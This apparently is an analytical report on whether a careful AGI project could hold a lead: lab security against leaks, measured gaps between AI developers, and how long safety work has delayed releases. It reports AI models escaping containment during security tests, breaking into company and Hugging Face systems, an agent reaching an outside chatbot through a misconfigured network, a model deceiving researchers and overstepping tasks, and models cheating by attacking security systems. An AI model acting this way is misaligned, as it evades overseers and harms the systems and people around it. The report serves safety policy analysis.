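The 20 experts on AI and security whom RAND consulted worried most about leaks through people. Employees can accidentally reveal an idea in a conference talk or a casual conversation. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to pass on. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is simple enough that an overheard phone call could have given it away.

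A rival can even learn from a product that anyone can buy. In distillation, developers train one AI model on the answers of another, which can give the new model some of the older one's abilities without their having to repeat all the research behind them. A company can limit how many questions a customer asks or hide the model's reasoning, but customers still see the answers. An AGI project that kept its system private would avoid this kind of leak but would lose the income from sales.

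The Chinese company DeepSeek shows how useful distillation can be. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, its V3 and R1 models competed with leading American models on several tests after training with about a tenth of the computing power and budget. They attribute this partly to better algorithms, including distillation from models that reason step by step. Developers can also distill their own models, so the result does not show how much DeepSeek learned from its rivals. The saving was also smaller than DeepSeek's reported cost of $5.6 million suggests, because that figure covered only the final training run. Analysts estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

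### How well do AI companies protect themselves?

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND defined five security levels by the strength of the attacker each should stop. The 2026 RAND report applies the same scale to ideas, which are harder to protect than weights because they are spread across documents, messages and people's memories.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Size of the operation | What protecting ideas would require |
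|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person for several days, up to $1,000 | Basic security, with little effect on daily work |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person for several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| 3 | Criminal groups, and insiders with fewer resources but more access | Ten people for several months, up to $1 million | Formal divisions between secret projects, and monitoring of staff |
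| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hackers | 100 people for a year, up to $10 million | Isolated networks, strict travel rules, and remote work only from approved places |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people for years, up to $1 billion | No remote work on secret ideas, and perhaps living quarters on site |

Yudkowsky's "adequate" security is close to level 4, since he wanted the code to be secure enough that major governments could steal it only with unusual effort. AI companies do not publicly state which level they have reached, according to *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organization FAR.AI. The speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their laptops, which would fall short of RAND's benchmark for level 2. The 2026 RAND report is somewhat more hopeful, suggesting that most leading developers may already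 take many of the precautions that levels 1 and 2 require for ideas.

Reaching the higher security levels could take longer than the lead they are supposed to protect. RAND expects the facilities for level 5 to take years to build and approve, and some measures may need a government's help. A project that waits until it has a one-year lead to start building these facilities will be too late. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, is a first version of a standard for level 5 AI data centers.

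In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues that market forces alone will not make AI companies secure enough, even though these companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. A company presumably considers its own losses from a theft, but not all the harm to others if a dangerous system gets out.

Two incidents in October 2026 tested the security of leading companies. Cathedral, a startup a few months old, announced on 26 October that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents reached salary details, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models. They got in through software from outside suppliers. Anthropic said they never reached its model weights, source code or customers' conversations.

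The companies disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security and of not disclosing all its tests. Cathedral said it had accessed as little data as possible. Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to a supplier's (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*).

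Earlier that month, the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer and accused him of hiding a recording device in a conference room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the device on 30 September, identified the employee and fired him. He had no authority to enter the room. The company saw no sign that he had improperly accessed weights, source code or customer data, and the criminal complaint does not specify how he might have planned to use the recordings. In November, Ifeng reported that he had pleaded not guilty.

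As far as the companies know, neither incident exposed any weights. But protecting the weights is not enough to protect a lead, because people also discuss ideas in messages and meetings. A hidden microphone, for example, could record someone explaining how to train a better model. Nobody has shown that either incident gave a rival an important idea.

### The case against closure

Secrecy makes it harder to find out whether a safety plan works. Arbital quotes Phil Zimmermann, who invented the encryption program PGP. As a student, he devised a code that he thought even intelligence agencies could not break. Years later he found the same code in introductory textbooks as a homework exercise in code-breaking. AI researchers make similar mistakes. Marcus Hutter designed AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximizes a reward signal, and assumed that its creators would control the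 signal. His student Nick Hay pointed out that AIXI could get more reward by seizing control of the signal.

Arbital proposes showing safety plans to outside experts while keeping some discoveries about building advanced AI secret. This works for a safety method that does not make AI more capable, but many safety methods do. RAND's example of a valuable secret is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made InstructGPT both better aligned and more useful. Keeping it secret would have given its inventors a commercial advantage but deprived other developers of a safety technique.

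Secrecy can also slow safety research within a project. At RAND's higher levels, people may see only part of the work, although AI researchers often need to combine ideas from several areas. The experts whom RAND consulted mostly agreed that strong security is expensive, but not on whether it is worth the cost. For a project that wants to preserve its lead, secrecy is worth the delay on average if:

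**reduction in the chance of a leak × months of lead that a leak would cost > months of delay from secrecy**

Suppose a project has 24 months of work left and secrecy makes it take 10% longer, a delay of 2.4 months. If a leak of its ideas would shorten the project's lead by 5 months, and secrecy cuts the chance of a leak from 80% to 20%, secrecy preserves an average of 3 months of lead, slightly more than the delay. If secrecy makes the work take 20% longer, the delay is 4.8 months and secrecy reduces the lead overall.

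The case for protecting weights is stronger. If a theft would erase the whole 12-month lead, the same reduction in risk saves 7.2 months on average. RAND therefore says that a company might reasonably choose level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas. Yudkowsky would reject this calculation because he expects a leak at the wrong moment to destroy the world, and he would accept almost any delay to prevent one.

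Secrecy also concentrates power, because outsiders cannot object to plans they do not know about. Yudkowsky relied on trustworthy command to prevent abuse. He thought the board of an adequate project would not object if the technical leaders were ready to erase the disks if the board suddenly tried to release the AI to everyone. That protects the world from a reckless board but leaves it dependent on a few technical leaders. RAND's measures for security level 2 include protecting whistleblowers, which would let staff report misconduct without making the technology public.

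Rivals may also race harder when they cannot see what a secret project is doing. They may overestimate its lead or assume it is careless, and cut their own safety work to catch up. Yudkowsky thought openness had done more harm. He believed DeepMind had been trying to build an adequate lead until Elon Musk made openness fashionable and started an arms race. Secrecy and openness could both intensify a race, since published research helps rivals catch up.

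A project could let independent inspectors check its safety work and report their conclusions without revealing its methods. METR's 2026 study of Anthropic worked similarly, but so much of the evidence was redacted that a rival would have had to trust METR's judgment.

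## How large have the leads between AI developers been since 2022?

Yudkowsky wanted a careful AGI project to be one or two years ahead of its less careful rivals. The public record since 2022 shows one lead of about a year, held by OpenAI with GPT-4. Most later leads lasted a few months, and the top American companies have sometimes overtaken each other within weeks.

### Counting the gap

The simplest way to measure a gap between two companies is to compare when they first reach the same score on one test. If one company releases a model on 1 March that scores 80%, and its rival first releases one that does on 1 July, the rival is four months behind at that level. Because a model may happen to be good at one test, researchers usually combine many tests into an index. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI), for example, OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

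In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured gaps on the day an open-weight model's weights became public, looking back to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as high. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for every day, including the days between releases.

The daily method tends to give larger gaps. A follower's best score stays the same until its next release, so it falls another day behind every day. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026, and 93 days behind on 3 December. If a developer is *L* months behind at each release and releases a model every *T* months, then:

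**average gap = *L* + *T* / 2**

A developer that is 2 months behind at each release and releases a model every 6 months is therefore 5 months behind on average.

### Why estimates disagree

Researchers have put the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, from two to more than seven months behind the frontier. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) compared its own results with those DeepSeek had published. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

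| Tests | Closest American model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Those DeepSeek chose to report | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 |
| Artificial Analysis's index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI's simulated attack on a company network | Worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 |
| CAISI's tests in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 |

Part of the disagreement arises because the gap between models varies by skill. In CAISI's results, V4 Pro solved 97% of the problems in one mathematics competition, against 100% for GPT-5.5, the strongest American model in the comparison. On PortBench, a test of rewriting programs in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

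Developers can also tune their models to well-known tests. PortBench is not public, so DeepSeek could not have prepared for it. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* found open models 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks but 8–10 months behind on private ones. SPAR (2026) found that developers' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than scores from independent evaluations, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies.

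CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which makes its estimate more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. But outsiders cannot repeat the private tests. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI probably has a political agenda, and that independent measurements show a roughly constant gap, while CAISI's show a widening one.

None of these methods can include a model that nobody outside the company has seen. If the leader finishes a model long before releasing it, its real lead may be longer than the public one:

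**real lead = public lead + months the leader held its model back − months the follower held its model back**

Suppose a leader finishes a model and waits 7 months to release it, and a rival releases an equally good one 12 months after the leader's release, having waited only 2 months. The leader was 17 months ahead, although the releases were 12 months apart. If the follower waits longer than the leader, perhaps because it tests more carefully, the release dates will make it look further behind than it is.

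### The leading American companies

The gaps among OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the smallest. The scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 show how quickly they overtook each other:

| Leading model | Released | ECI | First rival to pass it | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 7 August 2025 | 150.0 | Gemini 3 Pro (Google), 153.5 | 103 days |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | GPT-5.2 (OpenAI), 153.7 | 23 days |
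| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 11 December 2025 | 153.7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic), 155.3 | 56 days |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro (OpenAI), 157.7 | 14 days |

Six days after Google passed GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 came within a fraction of a point of GPT-5. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released nearly equal models on the same day. Many of these differences are smaller than the index's margin of error, so the shortest leads are better described as ties.

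Artificial Analysis's October 2026 scores show a somewhat clearer leader. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports scores of 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for both OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Anthropic also led on 3 December in Raschka's comparison, with Claude Fable 5.2. Each of the three companies has therefore led at some point since August 2025.

### The United States and China

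According to Epoch AI's figures, every model at the frontier from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. The best Chinese model was 7 months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Epoch AI treated two models as equal if their scores were within one point. CAISI's figure of 8 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro is close to this average.

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index found that the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one, according to The Next Web (2026). Caixin Global's *US and China reach near parity in AI model performance, report finds* (2026) describes the gap as largely closed.

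A difference of 2.7% does not measure how long China would need to catch up. When the best models are close to a perfect score, a small difference can represent many months of progress. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro was at most three percentage points behind GPT-5.5, but CAISI estimated that it was about eight months behind overall. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro 800, so if V4 Pro has an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have about a 93% chance.

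### Closed and open-weight models

The gap between closed and open-weight models matters to MIRI's argument because anyone can download an open-weight model, including people who do not care about safety. The gap shows roughly how long an ability stays with a few companies. It is also similar to the gap between the United States and China, since nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

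Epoch AI found that open models trailed the leading models by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025, and by four months from January to late May 2026. The 2026 estimate favors open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If catching up required a higher score in the main estimate, the average gap for 2026 would be six months.

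Raschka's figures for single releases vary more:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Days behind |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | July 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo (Amazon) | December 2026 | 175 |

Even these gaps depend on the index. Llama's 71 days are counted from 13 May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up*, which uses a different mix of tests, lists DeepSeek V3 as the open model that matched GPT-4o, in December 2024, a gap of seven months.

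Hacking skills have usually taken longer to spread. AISI found that open models were 6–10 months behind in hacking through most of 2025, and 4–7 months behind in July 2026. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 6–7 month gap in hacking in October 2026, and a gap of about 7 months on a test of understanding photos of half-built IKEA furniture.

### GPT-4, the longest lead

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI's American rivals took about a year to catch up. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024 and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March. Both companies reported better results than GPT-4's on most of the tests they published. In Epoch AI's data, the first Chinese model to surpass GPT-4 came out in May 2024, 14 months after GPT-4's release.

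OpenAI may have been further ahead than these dates suggest. According to ChinaTalk's *What it takes to compete in AI*, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, about seven months before its release and 21 months before a Chinese model passed it. Rivals also had their models for some time before releasing them, so counting from August 2022 probably overstates the lead somewhat.

OpenAI also kept improving its models during that year. After it released GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023, a speaker on ChinaTalk said that no open model came close even to the original GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. About a year later, an open model from China was competing with OpenAI's newest kind of system.

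### DeepSeek-R1, a quick follower

OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, on 20 January 2025, which was 130 days after the preview and 46 days after the full version of o1.

OpenAI had not published o1's training method and did not let users see the model's full reasoning. But it had shown that this kind of training worked, so rivals knew what to try. DeepSeek could also build R1 from V3, a general model it had just finished. It then published R1's weights and a description of how it had trained the model, which left later developers much less to work out.

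Reasoning models had reached China within about four months, but Chinese developers took longer to match OpenAI's next big step, o3. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and at the end of that year Epoch AI still had no Chinese model with a higher score. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed o3 in Epoch AI's later figures, but it came out in January 2026, more than nine months after o3.

### Kimi in 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reported that the model had "all but erased" the American lead, after beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of building websites and other user interfaces.

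Other tests gave more mixed results. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) found that, in Moonshot's own published results on 35 benchmarks, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that K3 was well below the latest American models at hacking.

Kimi K3.1 Pro came closer in October. It scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's public index, three points below Claude Opus 5.5 but two above the best models from OpenAI and Google, which briefly put a Chinese company ahead of two of the three leading American companies. The index combines ten evaluations, according to Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so the result did not depend on a single test.

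Kimi K3.1 Pro was still behind on hacking. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Kimi performed about as well on three new simulated networks as an Anthropic model from June 2026, about five months before Moonshot published Kimi's weights. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, although the open models had become more dangerous.

The gap between open models and the frontier on general indexes has not consistently shrunk either. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on that date, but Raschka found that the best open model was then 93 days behind.

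### What widens and narrows a gap

Computing power is the leaders' clearest advantage. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. The Next Web reports private AI investment of $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1.

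The RAND report on algorithmic secrets found that leading developers use about five times as much computing power each year as the year before. At that rate, having ten times as much computing power is equivalent to a 17-month lead. The measured gap between the two countries is usually less than half that. The comparison is rough, because spending is not the same as the computing power behind one model, but it suggests the followers make up much of the difference in other ways.

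One way to keep up is to share methods. aiproem, in *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, reports being told that DeepSeek publishes a strong general model and other Chinese companies improve it with further training instead of each paying to build their own. Distillation from American models, published research and staff who change jobs probably help too.

American export controls are meant to widen the gap by limiting China's access to advanced chips. Chinese companies had got around them partly by renting Nvidia chips in overseas data centers instead of importing them. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that if Moonshot lost all access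 to rented overseas chips, it would expect the time between its major releases to double to a year or more.

The formula for the average gap shows roughly what that would do. If Moonshot stays about 2 months behind at each release but releases a model every 12 months instead of every 6, its average gap grows from 5 months to 8. It would probably also be further behind at each release, because it would have less computing power for experiments. But if another Chinese developer released a good model in between, the gap between the countries would grow less. The measurements above don't yet reflect the effect, since Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights two weeks before the rule began.

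### Would any of these leads have been enough?

OpenAI's lead with GPT-4 is the only one to have reached roughly the one year that Yudkowsky set as a minimum, and its rivals caught up once they tried. No publicly known lead comes close to the two years he considered adequate. A typical seven-month lead over China would allow a few rounds of testing and repair, but a careful American company also has American rivals, and recent public leads among American companies have been about three months at most.

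A company's lead might be longer in private than in public. But for a company with a three-month public lead to be two years ahead in private, it would have to hold its models back 21 months longer than its rivals do. That seems unlikely for companies that release new models every few months.

These gaps mostly measure how fast developers can follow, which is easier than going first. A follower knows that the goal is reachable and often has a published method or a finished product to study. Interconnects describes open models as in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. DeepSeek took 130 days to follow OpenAI's preview of o1, but nobody knows how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had never built o1.

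The difference matters if the careful project pauses before it reaches AGI. Its rival can copy its way to the point where the project stopped, but has to find the rest of the way itself. The lead at the finish is then:

**lead = present gap + rival's time for the remaining work − careful project's time for it without precautions**

Suppose a careful project is 4 months ahead of its rival and could reach AGI in 12 months by cutting every corner. If it pauses, the rival catches up after 4 months. If the rival, with nobody left to copy, then works half as fast as the leader would have, it needs another 24 months and reaches AGI in month 28. That is 16 months after the careful project could have finished, so the lead is four times the present gap. If the rival works as fast as the leader would have, the lead is still only 4 months.

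A Chinese or open-weight developer might well be slower without someone to follow, although nobody has measured by how much. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each been first with an advance in the past 16 months. If one of them paused, not having its models to copy would give the other two little reason to slow down.

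## How long have safety measures delayed real AI systems?

A lead helps a careful project only if it outlasts the safety delay. Recent public leads among American companies lasted 14 to 103 days. In 2022 and 2023, safety work and caution held up some releases for six months to a year, while the delays companies disclosed in 2026 ran from under two weeks to about two months.

Some of these figures do not measure a safety delay in MIRI's sense. A company that waits six months to sell a finished model can spend those months training the next one, so its progress toward AGI may hardly slow.

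### Which measures slow the next model?

Alignment training and pre-release testing delay the model a company has just built. They delay the next model only if it needs the same people or chips, or if the company wants the test results before continuing. A restricted release, in which only selected customers get the model, costs the company income but lets its researchers keep working.

Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic announced its most capable model on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to a closed network of partners, because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Development continued, and by August, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic had a model somewhat more capable than the later Claude Mythos 5 and planned to keep it for internal use.

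Cancelling a model is more expensive, since the company loses the sales and perhaps some of the work. But its researchers can reuse most of what they learned, and only a pause in training directly stops the next model.

Safety work can also slow training without pausing it, by taking up chips. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitors. If that activity takes up half of a project's chips and the project cannot get more, work that would have taken 100 days takes 110.

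The distinction between releasing a model and building the next one matters much less for the AGI itself. A careful project cannot use its AGI to remove the danger until it trusts the system, so every month of testing uses up a month of its lead. Delaying a release today may barely slow a developer's progress, but it may still give some idea of how long testing the AGI could take.

### From nine months to a few days

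The earliest good figure comes from Jan Leike's 2022 post *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, where he wrote that OpenAI needed about nine months to take GPT-3 through its first alignment pipeline. Staff collected prompts and examples of good answers, trained the model on them, and had people compare answers. They then trained a second model to predict those judgments, used the second model to train the first, and had people evaluate the result. They had to finish each step before starting the next, and most steps needed some debugging.

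By the time Leike wrote the post, OpenAI could produce "a pretty good model" within three months because it could reuse much of the code and data. That two-thirds reduction fits the low-tax thesis well. But Leike warned against extrapolating the trend, because at some point the same techniques will stop working on more capable models, and developers will need AI to help people judge answers that they struggle to evaluate alone. The tools for that were still unfinished.

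OpenAI said it spent more than six months after training making GPT-4 safer and better aligned before releasing it in March 2023. Some of that time would have gone into preparing a product anyway, so the safety work probably delayed the release by less than that. OpenAI could take this time without losing its lead because its American rivals needed about another year to catch up.

Anthropic trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 but used it for safety research instead of selling it, because it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It released Claude on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4. By then OpenAI had launched ChatGPT and won the first mass market for chatbots. Because Anthropic's decision to wait about a year was about competition, the delay is weak evidence of how long it took to make Claude safe.

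In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its new models, down from months. One GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that it had taken two months of testing to discover some of that model's dangerous abilities.

*Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that OpenAI moved faster because it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, and had built automated tests to keep pace. Automated tests can do in an hour what once took a person weeks. But they mostly find problems that somebody thought to test for, so they could miss a danger like the ones that took two months to notice in GPT-4.

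Outside testers sometimes get no time with a model before its release. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving the UK's AI Security Institute early access, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. Weeks earlier, the institute had reported unauthorized actions in 10 of 122 test runs, most of them by the previous version, Mythos 5.

### The pauses of 2026

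Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public for about two months. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Plans Wide Release of Mythos-Level AI Models in Weeks* (2026) reports that on 28 May the company said it had made "swift progress" on safeguards and would offer models with similar hacking skills to all its customers within weeks. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview. Three days later it suspended access to both until 1 July, but Willison (2026) records that it did so to comply with US export controls.

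That summer, OpenAI stopped some of its training. In July, OpenAI models in an internal security test had got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into part of the company's research infrastructure and into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI was also worried about Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the break-in. On 7 August, the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. OpenAI's earlier models had all ranked at least one level lower, according to *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026).

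OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety concerns. OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some safety research was also delayed, although the company moved that work to its more secure systems first.

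The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was at the Critical level and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release over several weeks. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra later that month.

Anthropic's behavior that August shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell whether a rival is pausing. On 14 August the company said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its own report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that, after Claude's break-ins during security tests, it had paused training for several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, the simulated settings in which a model practices. Most of this training had resumed by then, but some environments were still awaiting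 human review.

OpenAI paused again on 20 September after an AI agent, during a training task, used a badly configured part of the network to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes, a person began to check three minutes later, and staff stopped the task after two and a half hours. OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it looked for the cause and added two independent barriers. It still released two finished models, GPT-6 Sol and Luna, that week.

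On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) quotes the company as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that in tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to release it in October and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers got a successor to GPT-6 Astra at most two months later than planned. Nobody outside the company knows whether the cancellation delayed GPT-6.2.

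According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. A model now has to pass one safety review before staff can use it in their ordinary work and another before the public can use it.

Anthropic announced the latest delay on 30 November. It postponed the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, by at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that no particular incident prompted the decision. The company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment, and this could slow the next model further. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address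 security*, reports that chief executive Dario Amodei may extend the delay if he is not satisfied by January.

| Model | Measure | Delay | Reason given | Meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Alignment training | About 9 months | The first pipeline had to be built and debugged | OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 itself |
| First Claude | Held back from release | About a year | To avoid speeding up AI progress | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
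| GPT-4 | Alignment training and testing | More than 6 months | To make it safer and better aligned | No rival released an equal model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Restricted release | 63 days until Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Hacking skills | DeepSeek released V4 Pro |
| GPT-6 Astra and later versions | Training pause and later release | 2 weeks for much of the training, several weeks for the release | Hacking skills and the Hugging Face break-in | Anthropic said it needed no pause, then disclosed one |
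| Unreleased Claude models | Pause in riskier training | Several weeks | Unauthorized actions in security tests | OpenAI paused some training too |
| OpenAI's most capable models | Pause in training and evaluation | 11 days | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancellation | At most 2 months until GPT-6.2 Astra | Poor results in alignment tests | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro passed GPT-6 Astra on one index |
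| Next frontier Claude | Later start of pretraining | At least 6 weeks | Alignment and security of the weights | OpenAI proposed shared safety checks |

### Are these delays small?

They are well below Yudkowsky's estimate that safety adds at least 50% to a project's length, or two years if that is less. OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total. If everything had stopped on those days, then:

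**extra time = days stopped / days worked**

If all work had stopped during the pauses, OpenAI would have stopped for 25 days and worked for 67 from July to September, so the work would have taken 37% longer. From the start of the year to early December, the figure is 8%. Neither figure is exact, because some work continued during the pauses and some runs stayed on hold after them. But the 37% covers the worst three months on record, and a whole project would have to keep pausing at that rate for years to come near Yudkowsky's figure.

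Even so, a delay of a few weeks can lose a developer first place. Epoch AI's scores show four recent leads, and a delay as long as Anthropic's six weeks would have erased two of them. OpenAI said its own pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). A few weeks could decide the race if takeoff is sudden, but should matter much less if it is gradual.

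The delays also seem to have helped. OpenAI gave its models very hard or impossible hacking tasks, with an opportunity to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The older GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI credits several long-running alignment projects as well as the recent work, so the improvement did not come entirely from a few weeks of work.

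### What the delays paid for

MIRI can reply that no developer has yet taken the precautions its argument is about. If so, the delays recorded so far come only from current safety practices, and adequate ones could cause delays many times longer.

Most of the time that OpenAI lost in 2026 went into isolating its computers from the internet and monitoring its models. Engineers know how to do this work and can tell when they have finished. OpenAI's November document says that the company cannot yet rely on alignment alone to prevent harm during research, so it depends on containment at that stage. Two weeks spent improving containment doesn't show how long it would take to build a model that doesn't need it.

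The companies also resumed before they fully understood what had gone wrong. Yudkowsky wanted developers to stop after any surprise and find the cause before going on, and under that rule both companies might still be paused. OpenAI found the hole in its network within days, but closing it does not explain why an agent looked for one. Anthropic restarted most of its training within weeks, although it had found no single root cause for its models' behavior.

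Companies in aviation and nuclear power write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to operate. OpenAI does not claim to meet this standard. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings behavior that is hard to predict. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, said that serious preventative controls "still seem to be missing" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*).

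GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to interpret. On 1 September, OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, and 27 days later cancelled the next version for deception and overreach. A supporter of the low-tax thesis can point out that testing revealed the problem and that a replacement was on sale within two months. MIRI can answer that alignment did not carry over even from one version to the next, so a method that works on today's model may fail on a much more capable one. Both are fair readings of a single case, and no one can choose between them unless OpenAI explains what it changed in GPT-6.2.

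### What would settle it?

The length of a delay shows how long safety work takes only if the delay ends when that work is done. An announced two-week pause shows how long the company was willing to wait. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, similarly argued about the August pause that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet a reasonable standard instead of a fixed delay. The delay to OpenAI's large training run came closer to this, because the run restarted only after the company had put new requirements in place. But OpenAI wrote those requirements itself, during the delay.

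A better test would be for a developer to publish its standard before it begins, let outsiders check the results, and wait as long as it takes to pass. The standard would have to include problems that the developer has not trained its model to avoid. It would also have to stay fixed, because a company that lowers its standard under pressure will record a short delay whether or not safety requires a long one. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

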